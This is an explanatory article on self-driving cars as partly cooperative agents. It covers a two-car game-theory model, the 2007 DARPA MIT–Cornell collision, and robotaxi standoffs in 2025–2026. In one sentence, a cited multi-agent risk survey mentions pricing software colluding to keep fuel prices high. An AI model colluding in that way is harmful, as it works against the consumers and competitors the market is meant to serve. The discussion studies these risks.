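# Self-driving cars and other partly cooperative agents: how putting one's own goals first can cause collisions

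## What it means for road users to cooperate only in part

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, accelerating and braking, and the person at the wheel, if there is one, only supervises. Some of these cars are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver. On public roads, self-driving cars meet human drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and each other. Everyone involved has an interest in avoiding a crash, but when two vehicles reach a gap that only one can use at a time, each party would rather the other waited.

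A partly cooperative system is a group of agents whose goals overlap in this way without being identical. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a driver, a pedestrian or the software in a car. Such a system differs from a team, in which all agents have the same goal. For example, two warehouse robots have no reason to compete for an aisle if their owner counts only the total number of parcels moved. It also differs from a contest such as chess, where whatever one side gains the other loses. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes a range from pure common interest through mixed motives to pure conflict, in which mixed motives occupy the broad middle and pure conflict only a small part. Traffic is in the middle too, though close to the team end, because a crash is so much worse than a wait.

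The technical literature also uses "cooperative" in another sense. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls vehicles "cooperative" if they communicate or coordinate to get the best shared outcome, and "non-cooperative" if they act independently and may not trust one another. Two cars from rival companies at a junction are non-cooperative in this sense, which concerns how they make decisions. They still form a partly cooperative system, because their passengers share an interest in not colliding.

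### Whose goals a car pursues

A self-driving car gets its goals from engineers. They give its planner, the software that chooses its path and speed, an objective, which is a quantity to make as large or as small as possible. A simple objective might add up travel time, harsh braking and estimated collision risk, each multiplied by a number that sets its importance. Other planners learn by trial and error in simulation, where they receive a score, called the reward, and their behaviour shifts towards whatever earned more of it. These numbers determine how far the car puts its occupants' interests first. If the objective counts delay for the people inside the car but not for those outside, the car will push in where it can, even if nobody at the company intended it to.

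At least four parties have a stake in what the objective contains. The passenger wants to arrive soon and unhurt. The operating company wants repeat customers, more trips per car per day, and no lawsuits. Other road users don't want to be delayed or endangered for the sake of either, but they have no say in the design. A regulator answers for all of them together, so it has reason to care about total injuries and the flow of the whole street. An interviewee in the Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) asks about the first three: "Passengers? Robotaxi services? Other roadway users?" In the same article, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of the driving-software supplier Mobileye, reduces nearly all the moral questions about these cars to a trade-off between safety and speed, and says that shifting the parameters produces anything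 from reckless to overcautious driving. That seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves open whose safety and whose speed. A car that takes a tight gap can save its own passengers time by putting someone else at risk.

A single number captures how far an agent takes others into account. Call it the weight on others, w. An agent with weight w acts to reduce

own loss + w × the other's loss.

Here, calling an agent "selfish" means only that w = 0. At w = 1, the agent gives a second of the other's time the same weight as a second of its own.

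Psychologists call the same idea social value orientation (SVO), which *The impact of inequality on social value orientation* describes as the tendency to consider others' welfare compared to one's own. They usually write it as an angle φ. If your own gain is on the horizontal axis and the other person's is on the vertical axis, φ is the direction in which you would most like to move. A person with angle φ values an outcome at cos φ × own gain + sin φ × the other's gain. Dividing by cos φ gives own gain + tan φ × the other's gain, so w is tan φ. A person at 0° is selfish, one at 45° gives both gains equal weight, and one at 90° counts only the other's gain. Someone with a negative angle would give up a little of their own gain to see the other do worse.

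Questionnaires measure a person's angle by asking them to split imaginary money with a stranger several times. *Future of nature, our future* gave Polish and Swedish participants a questionnaire whose scores can range from −16.26° to 61.39°, or about −0.29 to 1.83 in terms of w. Of the 150 Poles, 116 scored as "prosocial" and 33 as "individualistic"; the corresponding counts for the 151 Swedes were 126 and 21. It would be rash to infer how someone drives from these answers, and some planners instead estimate the angle from how a driver moves.

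### Two cars at one gap

Suppose two cars arrive together at a gap wide enough for only one. Each can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, the one that yields loses 4 seconds. If both yield, they hesitate and start again, and each loses 6 seconds. If both go, they crash, and each loses the equivalent of c seconds.

| | Car B goes | Car B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | A loses c, B loses c | A loses 0, B loses 4 |
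| **Car A yields** | A loses 4, B loses 0 | A loses 6, B loses 6 |

The game closely resembles chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each would rather the other swerved. In chicken, a driver who swerves is better off if the other swerves too, whereas here a car that yields is worse off if the other also yields, because both then hesitate. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The two-car game has two obvious equilibria: A goes and B yields, or B goes and A yields. Nothing in the table favours one over the other. If the cars are identical and have no rule to tell them apart, any reasoning that leads A to go will also lead B to go. The only equilibrium in which both cars use the same strategy is a mixed one, where each goes with some probability p and otherwise yields.

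To find p, take A's point of view and include its weight w on B's losses. If A goes, its weighted loss on average is

p × c(1 + w) + (1 − p) × 4w,

because with probability p both crash, and otherwise B waits 4 seconds, which A counts at w. If A yields, the figure is

p × 4 + (1 − p) × 6(1 + w).

If either of these were smaller, A would simply take that option every time, and it would stop mixing. So in the mixed equilibrium the two must be equal. Collecting the terms in p gives

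p × [c(1 + w) − 4w − 4 + 6(1 + w)] = 6(1 + w) − 4w.

The bracket simplifies to (c + 2)(1 + w) and the right-hand side to 6 + 2w, so

**p = (6 + 2w) / ((c + 2)(1 + w)).**

The cars crash only if both go, which happens with probability p². The results below use c = 298, which gives round numbers. The rows with angles of −16° and 61° use the two ends of the questionnaire scale.

| Weight on others (w) | SVO angle | Chance that each car goes | Crashes per 10,000 meetings |
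|---|---|---|---|
| −0.29 | −16° | 2.5% | 6.5 |
| 0 (selfish) | 0° | 2.0% | 4.0 |
| 1 (equal regard) | 45° | 1.33% | 1.8 |
| 1.83 | 61° | 1.1% | 1.3 |
| only the other counts | 90° | 0.67% | 0.4 |
| any row above, with a right-of-way rule that both follow | | one goes, one yields | 0 |

Selfish cars crash 2.25 times as often as cars with equal regard for each other, because each of the two cars in a crash loses c seconds and a selfish car counts only its own loss.

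The cars still crash in 1.8 of 10,000 meetings at w = 1, when both are trying to minimise the same total loss. Better reasoning would not help them. If both cars must use the same probability of going, the total loss is lowest at 4/(c + 2), which is what the formula gives for w = 1. Two identical cars can't do better without something to tell them apart. Even cars that care only about each other's losses crash now and then, because when both yield, each loses 6 seconds, but if one had gone, the other would have lost only 4.

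A convention does remove the crashes. It is a rule that tells agents who goes first, such as "the car on the right goes", and it works because all expect it to be followed. Neither car gains by breaking such a rule alone, even at w = 0, because the car with priority loses nothing by going and the car without it prefers losing 4 seconds to losing 298. The rule also reduces selfish cars' average loss from about 6 seconds each to 2. Without it, they both yield in 96% of meetings, which accounts for most of their loss. If neither ever moved, the hesitation would become a standoff, in which vehicles block one another and none resolves it.

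### How far to trust the example

These time penalties are illustrative, since nobody would accept a crash to save five minutes. A more realistic c gives far lower crash rates. At c = 1,000,000 seconds, about eleven and a half days, selfish cars crash in roughly 4 of every 100 billion meetings. The ratio between the crash rates of selfish cars and cars with equal regard stays at 2.25 because c + 2 cancels, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the rates themselves.

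*Path Planning Games* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about self-interest with a richer model. Li and Vorobeychik simulated square vehicles on a plane, with random disturbances to their motion. Each vehicle minimised a weighted sum of its time to the goal and a measure of its own collision risk. The vehicles replanned one at a time, with the others' plans held fixed, until they reached an equilibrium, where no vehicle could do better by changing its plan. Li and Vorobeychik then computed the joint plan that minimised the sum of all the vehicles' objectives, and compared it with the equilibrium in four scenes: vehicles swapping places, vehicles side by side, and crossings with two and with three vehicles.

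The totals were close, but in equilibrium the vehicles arrived sooner and ran more risk, often much more. The gap was widest when they were swapping places or travelling side by side. Letting the vehicles correct their course along the way brought most of the solutions closer to the joint optimum. Li and Vorobeychik trace the lost safety to the same omission as in the two-car example: a vehicle does not take into account that its crash also crashes the other. Their vehicles all weighed time against safety in the same way, which real fleets will not do, so the size of the gap on real roads is unknown.

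Self-interest need not hurt the group. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) examines whether cooperation can emerge in traffic that mixes human-driven and self-driving cars when each self-driving car has its own objective and nothing outside enforces coordination. It draws on collective rationality, the idea that agents can end up cooperating as a group while each follows its own interest, and notes that such traffic can have several equilibria. The two-car example is a small case of this, since selfish cars behave perfectly well under a right-of-way rule. How much harm selfishness does depends heavily on which equilibrium the traffic settles into.

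The other large simplification is the randomness. Planners in ordinary traffic do not decide at random whether to enter a junction, though at least one research vehicle has done something close to this. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, addressed what engineers call the freezing robot problem: if a car always stops for pedestrians, they learn to step out in front of it, and it gets nowhere. Their remedy was a car that usually yields but sometimes, unpredictably, does not.

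They divided the paths of car and pedestrian into boxes and treated each moment of the approach as a small game of chicken, in which each side chooses "fast" or "slow" and the penalty for a crash is measured in seconds. Software solved the whole sequence of games in advance. While driving, the car drew its next action at random from the equilibrium whenever the two were on course to collide. In the solution, the chance of yielding at each step rises towards one half as the two get closer, but the chance of not yielding never reaches zero, so the threat of not yielding stays credible.

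Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of the car 20 times. The car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the participants had to take tiny steps to roughly match its speed. A person on board held down a switch and could cut the power by releasing it. When the car and pedestrian were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. Nobody was hurt, but there were three emergency stops, all with participants who later said they had been testing the person with the switch.

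The pedestrians' yielding followed the predicted curve well at distances from 4 metres down to 1, but only if the model treated a collision as equivalent to a 3-second delay, whereas the car's own controller used 100 seconds. Soni and Fox find the figure surprisingly small and offer several explanations: the car was too slow to do harm, a human stood ready to stop it, and people may have been avoiding an invasion of their personal space more than an injury. The experiment shows that a car can play the mixed strategy at very low speed with a safety operator, but it is weak evidence about what people would do in front of a car at 50 km/h.

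They remark that if both parties knew each other's position and speed exactly, there would be no game, because one of them would always be slightly closer and would go first. Uncertain perception brings the game back. The right-of-way convention "first to arrive goes first" works well, but it fails when both cars measure themselves as first.

### When each planner expects the other to yield

More realistically, a crash can happen without any randomness. A planner in traffic typically predicts what the others will do and picks the best response to its prediction. Suppose car A's planner estimates that B will go with probability q. The comparison from the derivation still applies with q in place of p, but the formula that gave a frequency now gives a threshold, and A should go whenever q is below (6 + 2w) / ((c + 2)(1 + w)). At c = 298, a selfish planner goes if it is more than 98% sure that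 the other car will yield, while a planner with equal regard goes only if it is more than 98.67% sure.

Now suppose both planners are certain of their predictions. A predicts that B will brake when faced with a car that is clearly going, because B loses 4 seconds by braking and 298 by crashing. B predicts the same about A. Each prediction describes an equilibrium of the game, and going is the correct response to it. But the two equilibria are different, so both cars go and they collide.

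Selfishness matters less here than it did in the table. A selfish planner needs less confidence before it moves, but with a realistic penalty for crashing, both kinds of planner need to be nearly certain. If the penalty is a million seconds, the selfish planner needs 99.9994% confidence and the other needs 99.9996%. A badly overconfident prediction exceeds both thresholds, so this kind of crash could happen between two cars with identical goals. To blame selfishness, one would have to show that the car would have held back if it had counted the other's losses.

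One collision of this kind happened in February 2016, when a Lexus SUV that Google was testing in autonomous mode in Mountain View, California, moved to rejoin the flow of traffic as a public bus approached on its left in the same wide lane. The software and the Google employee in the driver's seat both predicted that the bus would let the car in, and the employee did not intervene. In a statement reproduced by The Robot Report, Google conjectured that the bus driver might have assumed the car would stay put, and it attributed the contact to these mismatched expectations. Google accepted some responsibility because there would have been no contact if the car had not moved. Since the employee made the same wrong prediction as the software, the collision suggests an ordinary misjudgement more than unusually selfish driving by the software.

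Better prediction is the natural remedy, and it has to include a guess about which equilibrium the others are heading for. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters and Tomlin (2020) built a method for this and tested it in simulations of a robot moving among several people. The robot inferred the people's equilibrium from their motion and adopted it. This improved its forecasts of their paths, and everyone, including the robot, did better by their own objectives. The method presumably needs others who have already settled on an equilibrium, because two robots that each wait for the other to reveal its intention would again both yield at the gap.

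### Miscoordination and conflict

Some of these failures come from differing goals and some do not, and it helps to have separate words for them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, supply a pair. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ. They use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that the agents could have improved on for at least one of them without making another worse off. Nobody need be hostile. (They have a further category, collusion, for agents that cooperate where they ought to compete, as when pricing software keeps fuel prices high.)

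By these definitions, the crash of the two cars at w = 1 is miscoordination and the crash at w = 0 is conflict, though a bystander could not tell them apart. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not have "the same goal" in this sense because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, their goals are symmetric but not identical. Similarly, two robotaxis from one company may run the same software, but if it minimises the delay of the car it is in, they have opposed interests at every gap.

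The survey classes two self-driving cars on the same road as a case of miscoordination, because a collision would do far more harm than either car could gain from, say, a risky overtaking manoeuvre. That reasoning is fair about the absolute number of crashes, but the two-car example suggests some caution. Making a crash more harmful reduces crashes for everyone, while selfish cars still have 2.25 times as many as cooperative ones. Across billions of encounters on real roads, removing that constant factor would be worthwhile. Selfish driving can also cause blocked lanes and forced braking, where the private gain from pushing in is no longer small compared with the harm.

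The distinction also affects which problems we can expect better AI to solve. Hammond and colleagues think that miscoordination will tend to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not say the same about conflict, where greater ability may make outcomes worse because a more capable agent is also better at getting its own way.

Hammond and colleagues therefore claim that alignment is not enough. They call an AI system aligned if it acts according to the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Suppose engineers achieve this perfectly for cars. Passenger A is late, and her car acts faithfully on her preferences. Passenger B's car does the same for B. Both cars are aligned, but the times in the table for the gap are unchanged. Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable, aligned agents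 with very similar objectives can produce disastrous outcomes, and that safety research should put more effort into getting agents to cooperate on their principals' behalf.

If every car counted others' losses in full (w = 1), conflict in this sense would disappear and only miscoordination would remain. This is a one-line change in a simulation, but on the road someone has to make it in every car. Hammond and colleagues doubt remedies that modify agents' objectives when independent, self-interested companies develop the agents. A company that set w = 1 while its rivals stayed at 0 would make its own passengers wait for the rivals' cars.

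Their driving experiment shows how much can go wrong even when no agent is selfish. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was well behind the leading ones by 2025. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small, specialised set of examples. One copy learned from questions and answers about US driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle. The other learned from examples about Indian rules, which the experimenters said require pulling over to the left. GPT-4 wrote the examples and people reviewed them.

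In the test, the two drivers were on a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind them. A separate model, GPT-4 Vision, described each scene in text to both drivers, and each answered with a simple action, such as moving to the right lane or maintaining speed. A run counted as a failure if the two actions clashed and blocked the ambulance's path. The US driver and the Indian driver failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for two drivers without the extra training.

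That training gave neither driver a reason to get ahead of the other. Both learned to let the ambulance through, and either driver's rule would have worked if both had followed it. But they had no shared convention and no way to announce one when they first met. Hammond and colleagues describe the experiment as a simple one that may not reflect real cases with complex sensors and continuous control. That caution seems right, since a car picks its road rules from a map and doesn't need to follow Indian rules in Ohio. The result more plausibly applies to habits that no law settles, such as how long to wait before creeping into a four-way stop, where two companies can each train a sensible car and the two cars can still fail to coordinate.

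## The collision between two driverless cars at the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge

On 3 November 2007, two driverless cars built by different universities collided at a junction because neither car's plan allowed for what the other was about to do. They were competing in the Urban Challenge, a race that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, held on the streets of a disused air force base in Victorville, California. Of the 89 teams that applied, DARPA invited 35 to a qualifying event, and 11 reached the final. The cars had no remote control and had to obey the California traffic code while sharing the course with one another and with human drivers in Ford Tauruses. DARPA timed each team over three missions totalling 60 miles and added time penalties for dangerous driving. The driver of a chase vehicle followed each car and could pause or disable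 it by radio.

About four and a half hours into the race, Talos, a Land Rover from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Skynet, a Chevrolet Tahoe from Cornell University, collided at little more than walking pace. Both cars suffered minor scrapes and finished the race. The two teams then compared logs and published a joint analysis, *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), which describes what each car's software was doing at the time.

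### What each car could recognise

Talos's software sorted everything around it into static and moving obstacles, without trying to identify cars. It counted an object as moving only above 3 metres per second, or about 11 km/h. It marked out a no-go region in front of each moving obstacle, longer for faster objects, so that Talos would give way. Static obstacles got no such region, and Talos steered around them.

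MIT had tried recognising cars by their size and position, but the results were unreliable. During a test in June 2007, the software briefly lost track of a vehicle waiting at an intersection, then detected it again and gave it a new identification number. The vehicle now seemed to have just arrived, so Talos went ahead of it, out of turn. After that, the team switched to the static/moving distinction. The speed threshold was high because a fixed object can appear to move when the sensor is moving. For example, a patch of wall seen through a narrow gap looks much like an approaching car.

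Skynet tracked individual objects by estimating which laser, radar and camera readings belonged to which obstacle. When it assigned readings wrongly, a phantom obstacle could appear in an empty lane. Skynet also modeled the lanes crudely, using straight segments between the GPS points that DARPA supplied. On a sharp turn, these segments left out a large part of the real road. At the junction where the cars collided, concrete barriers took up much of the remaining lane area, so a small error in a barrier's estimated position could make Skynet's software calculate that there was no way through.

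### The sequence of events

Skynet arrived first. It drove about two car lengths into the junction and braked hard for a phantom obstacle. The phantom disappeared after about two seconds, but by then the software had declared the lane blocked and started a recovery routine, which reversed the car towards the stop line. (Fletcher and colleagues put the distance at about three car lengths in one passage and at one in another.)

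Talos had been queuing behind Skynet's chase vehicle. A bug in Talos's map made the lane 3 metres too wide on the left, and Talos used the extra room to pull up alongside the chase vehicle. Talos was heading for a point on the stop line when Skynet reversed onto that point, so Talos stopped and waited.

Skynet then moved forward and stopped again. Its recovery routine was already ignoring small obstacles and now ignored the lane boundaries too, but the software still found no usable path. The routine did not allow a second reversal, to prevent an endless loop. Skynet started a timer and remained stopped in the junction.

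With the stop line clear, Talos drove up to it, made its usual check for traffic from the left, and found none. Its next goal was further along the road that both cars were joining. Skynet was in the way, and Talos detected it as a group of static objects. The software normally reserved a buffer behind a vehicle to make Talos queue, but it left out the buffer inside intersections, where MIT had assumed that static objects would be things like signposts and traffic islands. Talos planned a path around Skynet's left side, followed by a right turn to line up with the new lane.

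Just as Talos pulled out, a slight change in the sensor readings made Skynet's path look clear, and Skynet set off. Its software ignored Talos, which was outside the lane Skynet had drawn and did not obstruct the path ahead. The sensors on Skynet's sides gave only a rough position for nearby objects and did not measure their speed.

| Time | Skynet | Talos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second before contact | Starts to track Talos as a moving obstacle | Is turning right, across Skynet's front |
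| 0.55 seconds before | Keeps its speed and heading | Has no path left that ends in a safe stop, and starts replanning |
| 0.5 seconds before | Loses Talos, which is too close to sense, and assumes it will continue as before | Is still replanning |
| 0.4 seconds before | Keeps its speed and heading | Is coasting when DARPA pauses it |
| Contact | Is struck near the front left headlight | Is moving at 1.5 metres per second |
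| 0.75 seconds after | Has come to a stop | Has come to a stop |

Talos's plan would have worked if Skynet had stayed where it was, and Skynet's would have worked if Talos had kept to the left. Each car treated the other as fixed or ignored it, and planned a sensible path through the remaining space. When they set off, neither car had predicted what the other would do. In the 2016 collision between Google's car and a bus, the car's software did predict what the bus would do, but the prediction was wrong.

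### The causes on each side

Fletcher and colleagues list seven contributing factors, which fall into three groups.

| | Talos (MIT) | Skynet (Cornell) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Could not track slow-moving objects | Assigned sensor readings wrongly and produced phantom obstacles |
| Software and planning | Drew the lane too wide because of a bug; kept too strictly to its target lane | Drew the lane too narrow |
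| The other car's intent | Did not expect a stopped but active vehicle to set off | Did not allow for the motion of a vehicle beside it in the junction |

The two teams regard only the wide lane as a mere bug. The other six factors reflect difficult trade-offs. The two perception errors came from opposite choices about how readily to trust a noisy sensor. Cornell's system accepted some false alarms, so Skynet stopped for things that did not exist, while MIT's used a high detection threshold to avoid them, so Talos drove close to a vehicle it had not recognised as one.

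The lane rules made the situation worse just before the collision. When Talos could not find a safe path, it was programmed to brake while keeping the steering of the last path that had worked, which in this case turned it towards Skynet. Its planner excluded paths that left the lane, even to avoid a crash. Both teams had tuned their cars to get into lane quickly because a qualifying test had required them to merge through heavy oncoming traffic. The collision happened on a one-way road, where there was no oncoming traffic to avoid.

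Fletcher and colleagues discuss intent by comparing the robots with a person who faced a similar situation earlier in the race. DARPA had paused Skynet on the wrong side of the road, and the driver of another team's chase vehicle needed to get past. The road had enough room, but the driver mounted the kerb to stay clear of whatever Skynet might do next. People are reluctant to drive across the front of an occupied vehicle even when it is standing still, and neither robot had anything like this reluctance.

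Talos made the same mistake more than once that day. Fletcher and colleagues count seven collisions or close calls between robots in the race, and Talos was in five of them. About an hour and a half before it collided with Skynet, it collided with Caroline, the CarOLO team's car, in an open area without lanes. Talos classed the slowly advancing Caroline as static and kept replanning a route around it to the left. According to *Caroline* (2014), an account of the car, Caroline was trying to pass Talos by pulling to its own right. The cars were facing each other, so both were trying to pass on the same side. The collision bent the mounting of Caroline's laser scanners, and DARPA retired the car.

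### Would less selfish cars have avoided it?

The cars were rivals in a race, and by the definition in the previous section both were selfish (w = 0). When Skynet smoothed its path, it minimised a cost of this form:

cost = bends + changes of bend + drift from the target path + crowding of obstacles + acceleration − speed,

with a tuning weight on each term. Talos compared paths by the time they would take, plus a penalty for going near obstacles or lane edges. Neither car's sum includes another vehicle's delay or damage. Other cars matter only as things to avoid hitting.

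Adding such a term would probably have changed nothing at the junction. In the two-car example, a planner with a higher w needs to be surer that the other car will yield, but a planner that treats the other car as certain not to move goes whatever its w. When Talos pulled out, its software treated Skynet as certain not to move because it had put Skynet in the same class as signposts. Skynet's software likewise detected no possible conflict with Talos. Multiplying an expected loss of zero by a larger weight still gives zero, so a car with equal regard for others would have set off at the same moment.

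Talos's encounter with another car earlier that day supports this. At a different junction it met Odin, the entry of a team called VictorTango. Talos waited for Odin, Odin also stopped, and then both set off, like the two hesitating cars in the example. This time Talos registered the other car as moving, braked and swerved hard to the left, and there was no contact. Talos had the same objective when it met Skynet about half an hour later, and the only difference was that it did not classify Skynet as moving. Fletcher and colleagues say that Talos would have yielded to Skynet too if Skynet had been moving at more than 3 metres per second instead of 1.5.

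In a later Cornell study, *Discrete and Continuous, Probabilistic Anticipation for Autonomous Robots in Urban Environments*, Havlak and Campbell (2013) replayed the logs of the collision with a prediction system added to Skynet. The system represents another car's possible future positions as bell-shaped clouds of probability. When the other car has a choice of roads, the system creates a cloud for each and moves every cloud forward using a simple model of how cars steer. If a cloud grows too spread out for the calculation to stay accurate, the system splits it into smaller ones.

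In the replay, Skynet compared these forecasts for the next three seconds with its own plan to drive on. The estimated chance of a collision rose to near certainty at 2.5 seconds ahead. Havlak and Campbell conclude that the system could have predicted the crash and so prevented it. The check covers only collisions involving Skynet itself, so even a wholly selfish Skynet would have had reason to wait.

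Their conclusion may be a little optimistic. The forecast depends on Talos's position and speed, but Fletcher and colleagues report that Skynet began to track Talos as a moving obstacle only in the last second. Skynet would probably have needed better sensors on its sides as well as better prediction. The two papers also give slightly different explanations for why Skynet stopped. Havlak and Campbell attribute the stop to a misplaced point in the road map, while Fletcher and colleagues attribute it to the way Skynet turned the points into lanes, together with the sensor errors.

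Skynet may have been able to avoid the collision even in the last second. Fletcher and colleagues call the collision inevitable by then, because Skynet had barriers on its right and Talos on its left. But a car moving at 1.5 metres per second can stop in about a quarter of a metre once it is braking firmly, and Skynet did not slow down. Braking would have protected Skynet's own bumper, so again Skynet had a reason to brake even if it gave no weight to Talos's interests.

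Self-interest could have had more influence earlier, when the teams chose their settings. A false alarm slows a car down in a race. A missed vehicle can lead to a crash that damages both cars, and a team that ignored the damage to the other car would tolerate more misses than it should. MIT might have chosen a lower speed threshold if it had given full weight to other teams' losses. But it would have had to halve the threshold to detect Skynet, and we can't tell from the logs whether a more considerate team would have gone that far. MIT itself also had plenty to lose from a crash.

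The crash came from failures of perception and from two planners that did not account for each other, which makes it much closer to miscoordination than to conflict. The cars had different goals, as in a conflict, but that difference did not cause the crash. If one owner had entered both cars and cared only about their combined time, the cars would still have collided with the same sensors and software.

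### What the teams recommended

Fletcher and colleagues first suggest combining the two approaches to perception, so that a car tracks movement and also tries to recognise vehicles. They ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recorded data. It found Skynet and the chase vehicle in only a fraction of the frames, and it also reported vehicles among the trees. Even a perfect detector would not have been enough, because a stopped car that is about to move looks much like a parked one. So they also recommend keeping a cautious distance from any vehicle that might set off.

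For emergencies, they propose ranking the planner's constraints so that a car will cross a lane boundary if this avoids a collision. In normal driving, richer maps could help the car judge how much it matters to stay in lane. The maps could record, for instance, whether there is oncoming traffic next to a lane and whether the shoulder is drivable, but they would have to be accurate enough to trust with people's lives.

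Fletcher and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is for cars to tell one another what they intend to do. Human drivers do some of this through eye contact. DARPA's traffic drivers found it unnerving that they could not make eye contact with the robots, so they watched the robots' front wheels instead. Fletcher and colleagues expect that messages between vehicles could eventually work better than eye contact, but note that many cars would lack the equipment, some would send inaccurate data, and in military use an enemy could jam the system. They suggest that a car should start with very conservative assumptions about others and relax them only when it receives a message.

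Messages between the cars would have helped Talos by showing that the objects in the junction were an active vehicle. They might have helped less with the timing. Skynet replanned ten times a second, and small changes in the sensor data switched its path between blocked and clear, so it could not have announced when it would set off. Rivals would also have to decide whether to believe a message, because a car that gains by going first also gains by announcing that it will.

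Of these remedies, prediction has the clearest record of later use. Some teams were already working on it. *Detection, Prediction, and Avoidance of Dynamic Obstacles in Urban Environments* (2008) describes a planner that generates several likely hypotheses about a moving obstacle's next move and looks for an action that is safe under all of them. By 2013, Havlak and Campbell had their system running in Skynet's planner, where it could track up to three vehicles and predict their movements 4.5 seconds ahead, updating more than three times a second. Google's test car was predicting the behaviour of a bus by 2016, and some later planners also estimate another driver's motives. A company can add prediction to its own cars without anyone else's agreement, whereas messages are useful only if other companies' cars send them too.

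## Robotaxis that blocked or touched one another, 2025 and 2026

Robotaxis now meet on ordinary streets, without the chase vehicles used in the Urban Challenge. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, and Amazon owns Zoox. Tesla runs the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals.

Journalists described four encounters in 2025 and 2026 in which robotaxis touched or blocked one another and no other road user obviously caused it.

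| When and where | Vehicles | Contact | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2025, San Francisco | Three Waymos | Minor, between two of them | A worker opened one car's door, and that car then backed away by itself |
| Reported August 2026, Miami Beach | Two Waymos | None reported | One car turned right |
| 25 October 2026, Austin | A Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab | None reported | Unknown |
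| Reported 4 November 2026, Austin | A Cybercab and two Waymos | None reported | Unknown |

Most of the evidence is phone footage, which can show where the cars stood and how they moved, but not what their planning software was predicting or minimising.

### Two Waymos on a dead-end street

The San Francisco case is the only one of the four with a company explanation. According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo said that two of its cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street, and that nobody was in them. This doesn't establish which car misjudged the space, and neither do the neighbours' videos, which begin after the contact.

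Accounts differ on where the third car came from. According to KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025), it came from the other direction and seemed to stop when it sensed the others. According to Landymore's *Two Self-Driving Waymos Just Crashed Into Each Other, Trapping a Third Waymo*, it was following them down the road. Either way, the other two cars blocked it, and residents could not get out.

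The end of the episode is clearer. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* describes a second clip, in which a worker in a safety vest opens the driver's door of the Waymo standing across the road. That car then backs up by itself, and the other drives away uphill.

The cars may have stayed put simply because they had crashed, though bystanders called this a standoff. Waymo's *What to do after a collision* tells riders that when a car detects a collision, it notifies the support team, who review and confirm it, and that the car may drive on to a safe place to stop. The woman who posted the video guessed that some protocol was holding the cars after they touched. Her guess fits this procedure, but Waymo's statement does not confirm it.

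A misjudged distance or a wrong prediction of the other car's next move seems a more likely cause of the contact than selfishness. Neither car had a passenger to hurry for, and the same company would pay for both repairs. Each car's planner may still have counted only its own car's delay, but scraping a bumper while turning round at low speed is a bad result even for a selfish car. A rule that only one car turns at a time might have prevented the contact.

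### The stalled pair in Miami Beach

In August 2026, Miami New Times reported on a 21-second video of two Waymos stopped at a junction near Fifth Street and Alton Road, with traffic building up behind one of them. The person filming says that both are trying to turn and "can't figure it out". Seconds later, one car turns right and people cheer. The paper could not say when this happened, and Waymo did not immediately reply to its questions.

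If each car really was waiting for the other, this was the outcome in which both yield. The cars needed a rule about who goes first. More regard for others would not have helped, because in the two-car example, cars with equal regard for each other both yield slightly more often than selfish cars do.

However, the clip doesn't establish that they were waiting for each other. A car can also be waiting for a light, a pedestrian or instructions from remote staff. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that a woman spent 50 minutes behind two Waymos at an intersection before she called the police. Those two cars may also have stopped for separate reasons.

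A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 produced many such cases at once. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that a substation fire knocked out traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a junction with dead lights as one where everyone stops and then takes turns. Many of the cars froze instead, as they did in any situation they could not interpret, and the remote staff who normally help them had too many requests to handle. Six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them manually.

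All these cars had the same owner and the same rule for taking turns. The rule did not help because a car that cannot determine whether it may go does not take its turn. The cars also ran the same software, so they froze for the same reason at the same time, and they all depended on the same support staff.

### Three companies on one street in Austin

The October encounter in Austin is the most interesting of the four, because no single company could have fixed it. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* gives the fullest account of the video. A Cybercab and a Waymo were heading the same way on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car, and the Waymo had taken the middle of the road. A Zoox then came from the opposite direction. It reversed a little at a time until a parked vehicle behind it blocked its way. The Waymo kept moving toward the Zoox, although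 there seemed to be enough space to pass it. The video ends before any of the cars gets free.

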